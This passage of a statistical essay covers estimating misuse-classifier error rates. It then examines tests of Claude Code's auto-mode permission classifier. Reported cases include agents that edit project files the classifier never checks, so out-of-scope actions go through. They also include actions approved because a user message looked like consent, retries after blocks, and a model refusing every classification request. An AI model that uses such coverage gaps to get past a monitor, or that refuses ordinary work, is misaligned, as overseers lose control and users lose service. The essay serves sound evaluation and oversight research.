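|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
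| Highest-scoring | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 80 | 124 |
| All others | 960,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 576 |

The estimated false negative rate is now 80 of 1,080, or 7.4%. It is probably at least 5%, because finding 20 misses is good evidence that the high-scoring sessions contain at least 49. This lower limit is much more informative than the earlier one of 0.2%.

The upper limit on the false negative rate hasn't improved. By the rule of three, the low-scoring sessions could contain up to 576 misses (3 ÷ 5,000 × 960,000). Adding these to the other 80 misses would raise the false negative rate to 40%. Half the labels went to 2% of the unflagged sessions, which left fewer for the low-scoring sessions, where the most misuse could be hidden.

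The usual standard-error formula hides this problem because it estimates the uncertainty in each stratum from the share of misuse found there. If no misuse is found in a stratum, that stratum adds no uncertainty. In this example, the formula gives an interval of roughly 4% to 11% for the false negative rate, which ignores possible misses in 960,000 sessions.

For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each stratum's share of the labels is proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of sessions in the stratum and p is the fraction of them that are misuse. If the low-scoring sessions contained only 18 misses, they should still get about three-quarters of the labels. The evaluator doesn't know p beforehand, so Wei and colleagues recommend estimating it by labelling a small pilot sample from each stratum. They add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless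 case to each pilot, so that a stratum still gets labels if its pilot contained no violations.

In their simulations, the best stratified designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling. The reduction may be smaller for misuse because misuse is rarer. Of the comments that passed their filter, 4.1% were toxic, which is about 400 times the share of misuse among the unflagged sessions here. A poor scoring model makes the reduction smaller but doesn't bias the estimate, since people still assign the labels.

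### Verification bias

The reviewers labelled one in 20 flagged sessions but only one in 98 unflagged ones, so an evaluator who forgets to scale up the samples gets very different, incorrect rates. The reviewers found 51 misuse sessions, of which the classifier had missed one, and 10,949 benign sessions, of which it had flagged 950. Without scaling, these counts give a false negative rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 8.7%.

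In medical research, verification bias arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors examine only those patients, the test appears better at detecting disease and worse at clearing healthy people than it is. For a misuse classifier, labelling only flagged sessions would make the measured false negative rate 0% and the measured false positive rate 100%, whatever the classifier's quality. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 medical studies.

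*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Applying the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group lowers the estimate to 57%.

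The standard medical correction, the Begg-Greenes method, uses the same arithmetic as the stratified estimate. It assumes that only the test result affected who had the examination. For a classifier, this means assuming that reviewers chose sessions at random within the flagged and unflagged groups. If they also added unflagged sessions because a victim had complained, scaling those up by 98 would greatly exaggerate the number of misses, so the evaluator should count them separately.

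The corrected recall is still unreliable when few missed cases are found. In the scan example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the estimated recall from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% recall after correction. The study had found no missed cancers, and finding just one would have reduced the figure to 70%.

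### When a model judge labels everything

A model judge could label all 980,000 unflagged sessions, which would remove the sampling error. But misuse is so rare here that even a very accurate judge would make too many mistakes. Suppose it correctly clears 99.9% of benign sessions (its specificity) and recognises 90% of misuse. It would find 88 of the 98 missed sessions and wrongly label 980 benign sessions as misuse. With 1,068 apparent misses and 1,000 caught sessions, the estimated false negative rate would be 52%.

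Human reviewers can cause the same problem. One wrong label in 10,000 would account for the only miss they found, and one session they couldn't decide on would represent 98 sessions. Several people should therefore recheck every apparent miss.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, they can work backwards to the true amount of misuse. The judge labels a share p of sessions as misuse. This share contains the misuse it recognises and the benign sessions it gets wrong:

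p = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true share of misuse, r is the judge's recall and f is its false positive rate. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the example, p is 0.10899% (1,068 of 980,000), f is 0.1% and r is 90%. The formula gives θ = 0.01%, or 98 missed sessions, which is correct.

The evaluator must estimate f from human-labelled sessions. Suppose the judge wrongly labels ten of 10,000 benign sessions as misuse. The 95% interval for f then runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected number of misses is about 665 if f is at the bottom of that interval and about −800 if it is at the top. Human labels alone gave an upper limit of 546, so adding a million judge verdicts has made the estimate worse. Estimating f precisely enough to know the number of misses to within 50 would take about 1.8 million labelled benign sessions, more than the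 agent handled all month.

Negative results also occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because specificity was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets corrected values to zero when the formula would make them negative. An evaluator who sets a negative estimate of misses to zero should still report an upper limit, because the negative estimate isn't evidence that the classifier missed nothing.

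The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled sessions and on the traffic. Its recall can easily be lower on the traffic, because the misuse that the classifier missed is probably harder to recognise. If the judge recognises only half of those sessions but the evaluator uses a recall of 90% in the formula, the estimate falls from 98 to 54.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) suggests checking a judge with Youden's J, which is r − f. The variance of the correction grows as 1/J², so a judge with a low J gives unstable results. In this example J is high, at about 0.9, but the correction still fails because f is ten times the true share of misuse. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses a warning sign better suited to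 rare cases. It measures how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the site's rules, and applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In this example, f is more than nine-tenths of the measured share.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines many judge labels with a few human ones, but it doesn't require the judge's separate error rates. The method starts with the judge's result on all the data and adds a correction for how far the judge's labels differ from the human labels on a sample (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023, *Prediction-Powered Inference*).

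Suppose the judge calls 11 of the 10,000 human-labelled unflagged sessions misuse, and the human labellers agree on only one. The judge overcounted by ten in the sample, which scales up to 980 across all the unflagged sessions. Subtracting 980 from the judge's total of 1,068 leaves 88 misses.

This estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 600 sessions either way, because the correction depends on ten mistakes in a small sample. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge's labels a weight:

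estimate = human estimate + λ × (judge's total − judge's total projected from the sample)

The weight λ is close to zero when the judge adds little information. Its best value here is about 0.08, so the judge has little effect on the estimate. The human estimate is 98, and the judge's 11 positives in the sample project to 1,078, so the result is 98 + 0.08 × (1,068 − 1,078), or about 97.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows how many human labels such a judge saves. The fraction saved is roughly R², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, which can be calculated from the share of sessions that are misuse and the judge's two error rates. For the unflagged sessions, it is 7%. It would be 43% if the judge's specificity were 99.99%, and 81% if it were 99.999%.

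The same judge is much more useful on the flagged sessions, where 5% are misuse. With its original error rates, estimating precision would take 88% fewer human labels. If its specificity fell to 95% there, because many flagged sessions resemble attacks, it would still take about 41% fewer.

The two methods need different kinds of labelled data:

| | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
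| Labelled sessions | Can contain more misuse than the traffic | Should be a random sample of the traffic |
| The judge | Must have the same error rates on both | Can have any error rates |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the Rogan-Gladen estimate and the basic prediction-powered estimate. When the labelled set had a different share of positive cases from the data being measured, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased. An evaluator can therefore use planted misuse sessions to estimate recall for Rogan-Gladen, but shouldn't mix them into the sample for prediction-powered inference.

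*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to a classifier's true and false positive rates. The basic version assumes that every session had the same chance of getting a human label, so in the running example the evaluator would have to apply it separately to flagged and unflagged sessions.

The published confidence intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations from *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the plain method's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 87% of the time when a tenth of the cases were labeled. Cross-fitting, which keeps the data used to fit a model separate from the data used to correct it, largely fixed this. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses a model to help choose which cases to label, reports a severe version of the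 problem on a dataset of rare events.

When misuse is rare, it is usually better to have people check every session the judge calls misuse. Reading 1,068 sessions would confirm 88 misses and remove all 980 of the judge's false positives. If the classifier caught 1,000 misuse sessions, its false negative rate would then be at least 8.1%. The evaluator would still have to sample the other 979,000 or so unflagged sessions, and the rule of three would apply to that sample.

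### Capture-recapture with two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An evaluator can do the same with two ways of detecting misuse. Suppose the classifier catches 1,000 misuse sessions and account investigators find 200, of which the classifier had caught 181. The estimated total is

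1,000 × 200 / 181 ≈ 1,105

The classifier therefore missed about 105 sessions, or 9.5%. This is also its miss rate on the investigators' cases (19 of 200).

The method assumes that investigators are equally likely to find a misuse session whether or not the classifier caught it. But some attacks are easier for both the classifier and the investigators to find. Suppose there are really 2,000 misuse sessions, half of them obvious and half well hidden.

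| | Sessions | Caught by classifier | Found by investigators | Found by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obvious | 1,000 | 950 | 190 | 180.5 |
| Well hidden | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 181 |

The evaluator sees only the last three numbers in the bottom row, so the estimate is still 1,105. The real false negative rate is 50%. The detectors are independent within each kind of attack, but across all attacks they mostly find the same obvious cases.

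The random sample could expose this error. If there were 1,000 misses among the unflagged sessions, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of them, and finding just one would be very unlikely. This check works only if reviewers can recognise the well-hidden attacks.

The opposite error occurs if the second source is reports from victims. A session that the classifier blocked in time will rarely appear in these reports, because it had no victim, so the overlap will be small and the estimated number of misses will be far too high.

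### Several sessions from one user

An attacker may have dozens of similar sessions, so the evaluator must decide whether to sample sessions or whole accounts. Suppose the 98 missed sessions come from five accounts and every account has about 20 sessions. A random sample of 10,000 sessions has a 63% chance of including at least one miss. A random sample of 500 accounts also contains about 10,000 sessions, but has only a 5% chance of including any of the five attackers.

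If the sample of accounts includes an attacker, it will contain about 20 missed sessions, which scale up to 1,960 and give an estimated false negative rate of 66%. The estimate will therefore be either zero or at least 66%, never close to the true 8.9%. It is better to estimate this rate by drawing sessions individually and reading the rest of an account only to decide on a session's label.

An evaluator who samples whole accounts should also calculate the uncertainty by account. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses a cluster bootstrap for a similar problem, repeatedly drawing whole research papers, rather than single comparisons within them, and recalculating the result each time. An evaluator can draw whole accounts in the same way. The bootstrap can't estimate the uncertainty when the sample contains no misses, because every redrawn sample will contain none either.

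Even a random sample of sessions describes only the month it came from. If there are five attackers this month, there could easily be two or ten next month, so a forecast of the false negative rate needs a wider interval than an estimate for the sampled month.

### Changes during the measurement

If the developer updates the classifier halfway through the month, the rates above may describe neither version. The same million sessions could have come from these two:

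| | Sessions | Flagged | Misuse caught | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version | 500,000 | 15,000 | 450 | 3% | 2.9% |
| New version | 500,000 | 5,000 | 550 | 11% | 0.9% |
| Whole month | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 1.9% |

The evaluator should treat each classifier version as a separate stratum and report its rates separately, though this leaves fewer labels for each. A version with no misuse found among 5,000 labelled unflagged sessions could still have almost 300 misses, so the evaluator couldn't tell from these samples which version misses less misuse. Replaying the same labelled sessions through both versions gives a fairer comparison.

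Changes in traffic cause a similar problem. If reviewers take most of their sample from the first week and a hacking competition begins in the third, scaling the sample up to all traffic will undercount the competitors. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing a fixed share of sessions every day or by weighting each week separately.

Fiedler shows that if a judge's error rates differ between two models, using one set of rates to compare them can reverse the result, even when the confidence interval is narrow. An evaluator who compares two versions of a coding agent should keep the judge's model and prompt fixed and check the judge's errors on sessions from both versions.

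### How many labels to collect

For a rare event, the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many cases the reviewers find. With k cases, the relative 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√k, so a 20% margin requires about 96 cases and a 50% margin about 15. The evaluator can divide the required number of cases by the share of misuse to estimate how many random labels are needed. Fewer are needed when the sample is a large part of the whole group.

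| Aim | Random labels needed |
|---|---:|
| False positive rate to within 20% | A few dozen flagged sessions |
| Precision to within 20% (4% to 6%) | About 1,700 flagged sessions |
| Missed count to within 50% (49 to 147) | About 133,000 unflagged sessions |
| Missed count to within 20% (78 to 118) | About 485,000 unflagged sessions |

At ten minutes per session, labeling the sessions in the last row would take one reviewer about 40 years. Webber found that giving 20% of labels to the retrieved documents and 80% to the rest was close to the best split for estimating recall in a range of searches, but left too few labels to estimate precision well. Changing the split can't solve the problem here, because even 133,000 labels is more than ten times the original budget.

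A developer may only need to show that the false negative rate is below some limit. If the classifier caught 1,000 misuse sessions, a rate below 10% means it missed fewer than about 111. By the rule of three, the developer could show this by labeling 26,500 unflagged sessions and finding no misuse. But if the classifier missed 98 sessions, which is within the limit, a sample that size has about a 7% chance of containing none of them. A classifier has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing this test.

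Stratifying by score can give a fairly narrow range with far fewer labels. Reviewers could label all 20,000 of the highest-scoring unflagged sessions and find exactly how many were misuse, say 80. They could then label 57,600 of the other 960,000. If they found no misuse there, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 50 more misses, and the false negative rate would be between 7.4% and 11.5%. That would take 77,600 labels, or more than six years of one reviewer's time.

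## A published measurement examined: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode relies on a permission classifier, so its error rates can't be used as estimates of a misuse classifier's. But Anthropic has published the classifier's false positive rate and miss rate, measured partly on real coding-agent traffic, which no developer has done for a misuse classifier. Outside researchers have also tested auto mode and measured a miss rate almost five times as high as the one Anthropic reported.

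### How auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked users before it ran a command or edited a file, and they approved 93% of these requests. Auto mode, launched in March 2026, replaces most of the requests with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the launch version. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run without a check. Shell commands and most other actions go to the classifier, which has two stages and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch.

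1. **A fast filter.** The model answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Calls that it clears run at once.
2. **A slower review.** If the filter flags a call, the model gets the same input again and reasons before it decides.

The classifier's input consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

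### The March 2026 figures

| Test set | Cases | Error measured | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Benign calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two can only clear calls that stage one flagged, so it lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate. On the staff calls, it cut the number of blocks from about 850 to about 40.

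The 0.4% comes from Anthropic's employees, whose work may differ from that of other programmers. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include reads and edits that skip the classifier. If half of the calls skipped it, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.8% of the calls it checked.

Anthropic doesn't describe any labelling of these calls either. It probably assumed that all 10,000 were benign and counted every block as an error. That would overstate the false positive rate if some blocks were correct. For example, if ten of the 40 were, the rate would be 0.3%. One person could have reviewed the 40 blocked calls in a day to find out how many were errors.

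The 17% is much less certain. It corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The count of nine is itself a guess, because the 6.6% in the same column doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%). Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Overreach that nobody noticed is missing from the set, and it may be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also used these cases to tune stage one and to choose what the classifier receives, so they weren't a held-out test. For both reasons, 17% is probably too low an estimate for staff traffic.

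The synthetic leaks have a narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but only for the kinds of leak that Anthropic thought to generate.

None of the three sets shows how common overreach is, so we can't calculate the classifier's precision from the table. Precision would be about 17% if one call in 1,000 were dangerous, and 2% if one in 10,000 were.

Anthropic's explanation of the misses is more useful to an engineer than the miss rate. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch.

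The figures also describe an old version. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It also receives the project's instruction file and, before a command that could destroy unsaved work, a report of what would be lost. Companies can rewrite many of its rules and list the servers and repositories they trust. Anthropic says pushes to a company's own repositories are among the most common false positives until the company lists those repositories as trusted. Two customers with the same version can therefore have different error rates.

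### From calls to sessions

If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% per call would produce at least one false block in about 18% of sessions with 50 checked calls, by the formula given earlier. The closest published figure to a real session rate comes from the payroll company Gusto. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports Gusto's own analysis, in which about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained a denial.

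The two figures are compatible. Either sessions with 26 checked calls or longer sessions in which the false blocks cluster would give 10%. Gusto's users, rules and classifier version also differ from those in the March test.

Gusto's 10% figure includes sessions with correct denials as well as false ones, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false denial. This limit holds only if all the transcripts came from auto mode, because if some sessions ran in other modes, the share of auto mode sessions with a denial was higher than 10%. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but a count of denials can't establish either point.

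A false block here usually costs less than a false misuse flag, because the agent typically retries and finds another route.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests were harmless but often vague, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each environment also contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

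The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 that went beyond the user's authority, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 that didn't (19.8%). The 95% interval on the miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%, which accounts for several actions coming from the same request.

**Actions that never reached the classifier** explain a small part of the gap between 81.0% and Anthropic's 17%.

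| Actions | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits, not checked | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that listed the test environment's jobs or stored objects. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder, so the classifier never received these actions. Including them raises the miss rate by about 11 points and lowers the false positive rate by 12.

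The 81.0% figure measures what a user of this test environment would experience, while the 70.3% figure measures the classifier itself. How much the coverage gap matters elsewhere depends on the project. A real cluster doesn't normally keep its job list in the user's project folder, but some teams do keep server configurations there.

**The choice of scenarios** matters more. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and more than half of the resulting actions were out of scope. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload and don't see it as a contradiction. Within the benchmark, the false positive rate rose from 9.2% for low-risk requests to 34.8% for equivalent requests involving production systems or shared branches, while the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%. Retries inflated some counts, because when an action on a group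 of services was blocked, the agent tried the services one at a time, and each further block was counted again.

Labelling may matter most. Among the actions it checked, the classifier blocked 30% of those labelled out of scope and 32% of those labelled authorised, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

A model judge, Claude Opus, labeled each action by applying a fixed rule about which tickets, owners and environments each request covered. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 points. Misapplied labels therefore don't explain the result, but the check couldn't test whether the classifier could have known the rule.

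In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and recorded 143 out-of-scope actions that the agents submitted for approval. For 132 of these actions, neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs contained the rule that made the action out of scope. For example, a request might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, while the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files.

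In this rerun, Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). The comparable figures from the April test, which also cover only actions the classifier checked, are 70.3% and 31.9%. The lower miss rate doesn't establish that the classifier improved, because the rerun had only 24 out-of-scope actions and used a different agent.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state its limits, and submitted the same recorded actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. Moving a threshold would have lowered one rate but raised the other. The drop in both is strong evidence that most of the errors came from missing information, though the added sentences were complete and correct by design, and users' instructions often aren't.

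The starting figure was 67% instead of 54% because the classifier doesn't always give the same answer. On the same 24 actions, it missed 13 in the original run, 10 in one repeat and 16 in another. An evaluator who ran the test once could have published a miss rate anywhere from 42% to 67%.

Yang and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier. Measured misses fell from 10 to 1 because Opus 5.5 refused all 197 second-stage requests instead of classifying the actions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions from a different benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

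Anthropic's policy and the benchmark's answer key can also differ on whether an action should be blocked. Anthropic wants auto mode to block an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the closest match by name, because the guess may be wrong. The benchmark treats an action as authorised if it affects the right target, so blocking a correct guess counts as a false positive.

The opposite disagreement arises when a command does more than its wording suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command, and the tool overwrote the project's source code. The approval was correct if judged by the user's request, but a miss if judged by the command's effect.

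Outsiders have trouble settling such questions because Anthropic doesn't offer the classifier separately. They can score it only on calls that the agent proposes. *Ajar* (2026) put the instruction to make each test call in the agent's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions. When the instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, probably because it treated the message as permission. The agent never proposed some of the calls, so auto mode's score covers fewer cases than those of the other defences in the comparison.

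### The August 2026 tests

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans in August and published new tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as a typical user approving requests by hand, which is a different question from how often the classifier errs.

A research vendor had 1,053 professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In 800 cases only auto mode caught the command, and in six only the tester did. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

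A gap of 800 to six is too large to be chance. But the testers were working on somebody else's code and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than users normally are. The 89% catch rate is for commands chosen because they were clearly dangerous, so the 11% miss rate doesn't show that the classifier had improved on its earlier 17% miss rate for real overreach. The study didn't measure false positives, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

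Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

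This is the best-designed test of the group because it includes held-out attacks from another team. The headline fall in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, is weaker evidence because it combines those attacks with ones Anthropic had studied. If the held-out attacks also started at 12%, the changes above would bring their miss rate to about 8%, so the combined figure may be close to the held-out one. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger classifier also blocked more benign calls.

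Anthropic had a model re-grade production sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

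These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions in either mode. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in at least 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, so auto mode could have the higher rate. Users also chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he does this for production infrastructure. Manual sessions could therefore contain more harm even if auto mode were no safer.

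**Prompt injections.** Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. That result is almost no evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off. The test was more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

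### What carries over to misuse classifiers

Several of the measurement problems with auto mode also apply to misuse classifiers, though its error percentages don't. A misuse classifier may also lack the fact that determines the label, such as whether a penetration tester has a contract. Evaluators should therefore report errors separately for cases where the classifier's input contained that fact and cases where it didn't. Engineers can reduce the first kind of error by improving the model, but the second kind requires better information or a different policy.

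The remedy that worked for auto mode would be dangerous for a misuse classifier, because a user's claim to have someone else's permission isn't reliable evidence. A user's statement of what they permit is good evidence for a permission classifier because the user has the authority to decide.

Labels for misuse are also harder to get. When an employee refuses an overreaching action, the refusal serves as a label, but attackers don't label their own sessions, and staff traffic contains very little misuse.

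The coverage problem applies directly to systems such as OpenAI's, where the safety reasoner receives only what the topical classifier passes on. An evaluator should publish one miss rate for all the agent's actions and another for only those the classifier checked. Repeating each case several times would show how much the verdicts vary. Logging refusals and failed checks separately from real verdicts would keep readers from mistaking a broken classifier for a strict one.
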